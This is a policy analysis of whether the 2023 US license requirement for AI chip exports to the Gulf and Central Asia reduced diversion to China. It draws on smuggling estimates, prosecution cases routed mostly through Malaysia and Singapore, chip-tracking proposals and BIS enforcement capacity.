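Researchers estimate that smugglers brought at most a few thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2023 and probably more than 100,000 in 2024. In the main smuggling cases whose routes are publicly known, the chips passed through countries that the October 2023 rule left out, especially Malaysia and Singapore. None of those routes ran through the Gulf or Central Asia. The requirement may have kept smugglers away from both regions, but there is little sign that many used them before it took effect.

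### Measuring success

The requirement succeeded if it reduced both the resale of chips from the listed countries to China and Chinese companies' use of data centers in those countries. Comparing counts from before and after October 2023 could mislead, because Nvidia sold far more chips in 2024 than in 2023, and Chinese buyers had more reason to smuggle once BIS had restricted the A800 and H800. Resale from Dubai, for example, could have risen, but by less than it would have without the requirement.

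Nobody has published such a count for either aim. A week after BIS announced the rule, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out a basic obstacle in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. A license names the approved buyer and address, but BIS kept no register tracking each chip through later sales.

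Chip companies often don't know whether their chips end up in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) argues that the law encourages exporters to do only the minimum checking, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. BIS can do little inside China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly restrict its investigations. Outside researchers had more success tracing sanctioned chips to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian equipment containing them, whereas nobody recovers hardware from Chinese data centers in this way.

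Remote use is even harder to count because no chip crosses a border and data center owners usually did not have to tell BIS about their customers unless a license required it.

### Restricted chips on sale in China in 2023

Reporters found A100s and H100s on sale in China before the rule, but they traced few of them to a particular country. In June 2023, Chinese sellers told Reuters that they often got chips from companies registered in India, Taiwan and Singapore, according to DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023). The 2023 rule did not cover any of the three. Lin saw the black market as a sign that chips were being resold from other countries, but did not name the countries.

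The illicit trade in controlled chips was small. CNAS estimated that hundreds of them, and plausibly a few thousand, would enter China in 2023, and thought independent traders were more important than state-backed networks. Early press reports involved tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 controls, so some of the chips on sale may have entered the country legally.

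Arguments for restricting chip exports to the Gulf were mostly about what might happen. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told DW that the main concern was that Chinese companies might use Middle Eastern countries to get chips they could not otherwise buy. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, a Saudi university with many Chinese students and researchers, was expecting 3,000 H100s by the end of 2023. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought US officials were more worried about espionage, reverse engineering or accidental transfer than about deliberate resale by the Saudi or Emirati governments.

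There was better evidence of Gulf trade with Russia than of diversion to China. In September 2023, American, British and EU officials visited the Emirates to discourage exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, apparently including chips useful for AI. This showed that restricted goods could pass through the country, but not that accelerators were going from there to China.

CNAS also recommended that Washington encourage nine places to check the buyers of sensitive goods: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Of these, the 2023 rule required a license only for exports to the Emirates and Vietnam.

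### Estimates of smuggled volumes

By 2024, journalists were finding brokers who handled hundreds or thousands of chips per order. Grunewald and Fist used these reports to estimate the total number of chips diverted to China that year. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, and ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips.

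A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The sellers' figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but some listings may have been fake, and few sellers gave quantities.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses two methods to estimate how much computing power was diverted to China through 2025. The first estimates how many chips left the legal supply chain. It starts with public allegations totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents, subtracts for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and adds for undiscovered cases. The second estimates how many chips were sold inside China by multiplying the likely number of sellers by their likely sales. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI combines into an overall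 estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's figure is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that roughly a quarter of the diverted computing power is publicly known, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. (A note to the same report puts the upper end at 60 percent.) Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

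The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Epoch AI modeled Chinese sellers much as Grunewald and Fist did, and both relied on many of the same news reports. Still, the growth since 2023 is too large for better reporting alone to explain. Individual orders grew from tens of chips to thousands, and many later cases involved chips that did not exist when the controls began.

These totals make it hard to argue that the 2023 rule stopped smuggling to China overall. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of extending it to the Gulf and Central Asia, because neither model breaks down its total by transit country.

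Whether the requirement reduced diversion through the Gulf cannot be determined from black-market prices. If it had closed an important source, smuggled chips should have become scarcer and more expensive. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but even a large premium could have come from the ban on sales to China itself.

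### Routes in prosecutions and investigations

The table lists nine cases since the October 2023 rule. Most of the quantities are alleged, and the cases may overlap. The last column refers to the rule's license requirement by destination, not to its separate test for Chinese-owned buyers.

| Case | Quantity | Transit places | License by destination under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | No |
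| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles area | About 1,600 chips | Malaysia, Singapore | No |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | $300 million of servers | Malaysia | No |
| Hao Global, Houston area | $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Not established | Unknown |
| Supermicro employees and a broker, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary; at least $510 million sent on to China | Unnamed country in Southeast Asia | Unknown |
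| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | Singapore, Malaysia | No |
| Keelung prosecutors, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | Taiwan | No |
| Megaspeed investigation | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Singapore, Malaysia | No |
| Broker's order reported by The Information | 2,400 H100s | Malaysia | No |

Seven of the nine routes ran through places the rule left out, six of them through Malaysia. The other two cannot be classified. None of the nine is known to have passed through a country the rule added in 2023.

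EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that exporters in a Los Angeles case declared Malaysia or Singapore as the destination of their shipments. Prosecutors said shipments to those countries didn't need a license at the time, whereas shipments to Dubai or Almaty would have needed one.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four US cases to about $974 million, but this total combines payments, the value of equipment and attempted exports. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) treats the full $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case as technology smuggled to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although prosecutors also allege that the intermediary diverted most of what it bought.

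The legal outcomes are mixed. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence. In the Supermicro case, the broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, a company co-founder pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant remained at large. Prosecutors charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. The owner of Earthmade was arrested over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

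Authorities elsewhere in Asia have brought cases too. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025, and ServerNews reported in July 2026 that Singapore had charged four companies over servers sent through Southeast Asia to China. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026. One was a senior Nvidia manager, whose indictment was the first known of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

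The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 percent of the alleged volume in Epoch AI's list, or 252,000 of 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between at least 136,000 Nvidia processors that the Singapore company imported and about 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

In Southeast Asia, the 2023 rule covered only Burma, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. If the intermediary in the Supermicro case, whose country is unnamed, was in one of them, about half of the alleged computing power on Epoch AI's list passed through a covered country. This seems unlikely, because BIS would have had to license the sale of a very large number of chips to a single buyer.

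*FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes another investigation, in which the Financial Times linked a network around a former Megaspeed executive to an alleged Cambodian crime group. That link does not establish that chips passed through Cambodia. US officials allege that the network diverted about 240,000 chips to China, nearly five times the number Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed. The executive has not been reported as facing charges.

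The known cases could be unrepresentative. US prosecutors are most likely to find schemes that involve American companies, and they might miss a Gulf dealer who received chips directly from a Taiwanese factory. However, when the Financial Times asked traders in China and nearby countries where their goods came from, the traders mentioned merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia, countries the rule did not cover.

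### Chinese use of data centers in the listed countries

Public reporting on remote use is also mainly about Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) gives Malaysia and Thailand as examples of countries where Chinese companies use data centers to train AI models. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

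There is no comparable figure for the Gulf or Central Asia. Few of the large data centers planned there were running by late 2026, so Chinese customers had much less capacity to rent. Licensing delays were probably one reason so few had opened, but the unopened data centers provide no evidence of whether their owners would have turned Chinese customers away.

### Why there are few known Gulf or Central Asian cases

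If the requirement deterred smugglers, smuggling through these regions should have fallen after October 2023, and BIS should have refused some suspicious applications or seen buyers withdraw them. Reporters did not document any smuggling there before that date, and the applications are confidential. The requirement could still have deterred smugglers without leaving evidence. For example, a trader who might have set up in Dubai in 2024 could have learned that H100s needed a license there and never placed an order.

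If smugglers moved elsewhere instead, the chip trade should have grown in countries without the requirement soon after the rule. The evidence would be stronger if some of the same traders were involved. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue did rise sharply, reaching 18 percent in 2024, and argue that Southeast Asia had too few AI companies to need so many chips. This is weak evidence of diversion, because Nvidia recorded sales by billing address rather than destination, and Southeast Asian data centers also serve foreign customers.

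It is even weaker evidence that the traffic moved from the Gulf. The same October rule cut off legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China, so demand for smuggled chips rose just as the Gulf became harder to use. Smugglers would probably have bought more chips in Singapore even if BIS had never extended the license requirement to the Emirates. Chinese sellers were already naming Singapore as a source in June 2023, and none of the cases in the table involves a trader known to have moved there from the Gulf or Central Asia.

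The remaining possibility is that little diversion passed through these regions even before the rule. Reports from that time are consistent with this, since they mention other countries. Traders also had practical reasons to prefer Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, which are closer to southern China and have large electronics industries.

But the lack of reports is weak evidence when the whole market amounted to hundreds or a few thousand chips. Trade with Russia shows how quickly a route can develop. According to Grunewald and Fist, Senate investigators found that Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan imported vastly more from US chip companies after Russia invaded Ukraine. If BIS had left these countries and the Gulf uncovered, smugglers might have turned to them as Chinese demand grew.

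A lack of earlier traffic is therefore the best explanation for 2023. The requirement may have prevented new routes from opening in later years, but the number of chips this kept out of China cannot be estimated from the evidence. Smugglers also had little need for those routes while they could buy chips in Malaysia without a license.

The November 2026 rule may provide a better test because it extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. If diversion cases now decline in those countries while new ones appear in the Philippines or Japan, it will be much more plausible that license requirements mainly shift diversion to other countries. A decline without new routes would be better evidence that the requirements deter diversion.

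### The cost to partners

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that the United States would push Gulf countries toward China if it refused to sell them chips. Morrison Foerster notes that partner governments and companies also protested the AI Diffusion Rule. These objections concerned a much broader rule, but the 2023 requirement placed some of the same burdens on Gulf and Central Asian buyers, who had to wait for licenses that their competitors in Singapore did not need.

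Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DW that the early restrictions could show Gulf partners how seriously Washington took technological competition with China. Soliman thought the Saudi and Emirati governments valued their relations with the United States too much to provoke it.

The largest Gulf buyers have so far behaved more as Daniels and Soliman expected. G42 phased out Chinese equipment, and both G42 and the Saudi company Humain continued to seek American accelerators. They had a strong commercial reason. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist judged the best controlled chip to be two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one. The pressure to buy Chinese chips could increase if that gap narrows, and may already be greater for smaller buyers with less influence in Washington.

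In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put more of the burden of stopping evasion on foreign governments, warning that countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Such threats may persuade governments to investigate local dealers, but they also make it riskier to rely on American chips.

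### Tracking chips after delivery

A license does not by itself tell officials where the chips are a year after delivery. CNAS proposed a register of exported chips, with random inspections. The number of inspections needed to detect large-scale smuggling is:

Inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If at least 10,000 of a million chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 230 chips to be 90 percent confident of discovering that at least one is missing. Two rounds a year would require about 460 inspections.

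Random inspections would be manageable in the Gulf. If G42 and Humain each received 35,000 chips and 1,000 of the combined total went missing, about 160 random checks would give officials a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This assumes that the register is accurate and that inspectors can reliably identify each chip.

Grunewald and Fist also recommend software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. They argue that BIS could make such proof a license condition without new legislation. The 2023 requirement therefore let BIS demand tracking for chips sold in Abu Dhabi or Astana, which it could not do for an ordinary sale in Kuala Lumpur until November 2026.

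Officials have attached security and reporting conditions to licenses, including those for G42 and Humain. The terms are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone regularly counts the chips.

### Too few inspectors

Grunewald and Fist consider BIS too small to enforce the controls. In 2025 it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

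BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on buyers worldwide in 2021, according to CNAS. Roughly 100 took place before officials decided on a license, and the rest after delivery. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips.

BIS relies on exporters to do much of the screening, which lets a small agency cover a large market. Nvidia says that it insists on strict compliance from customers and partners, and that illegal trade would hurt its business. US officials have reportedly found gaps in the company's checks (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

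More visits would not necessarily solve the problem, because inspectors need to verify individual chips, not just count machines. According to EconoTimes, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China.

Officers also need superiors who act on their findings. House Democrats have requested records on the Megaspeed investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Straits Times mentions reports that the Commerce Department ignored chip smuggling to China. If those reports are accurate, hiring more officers would solve only part of the problem.
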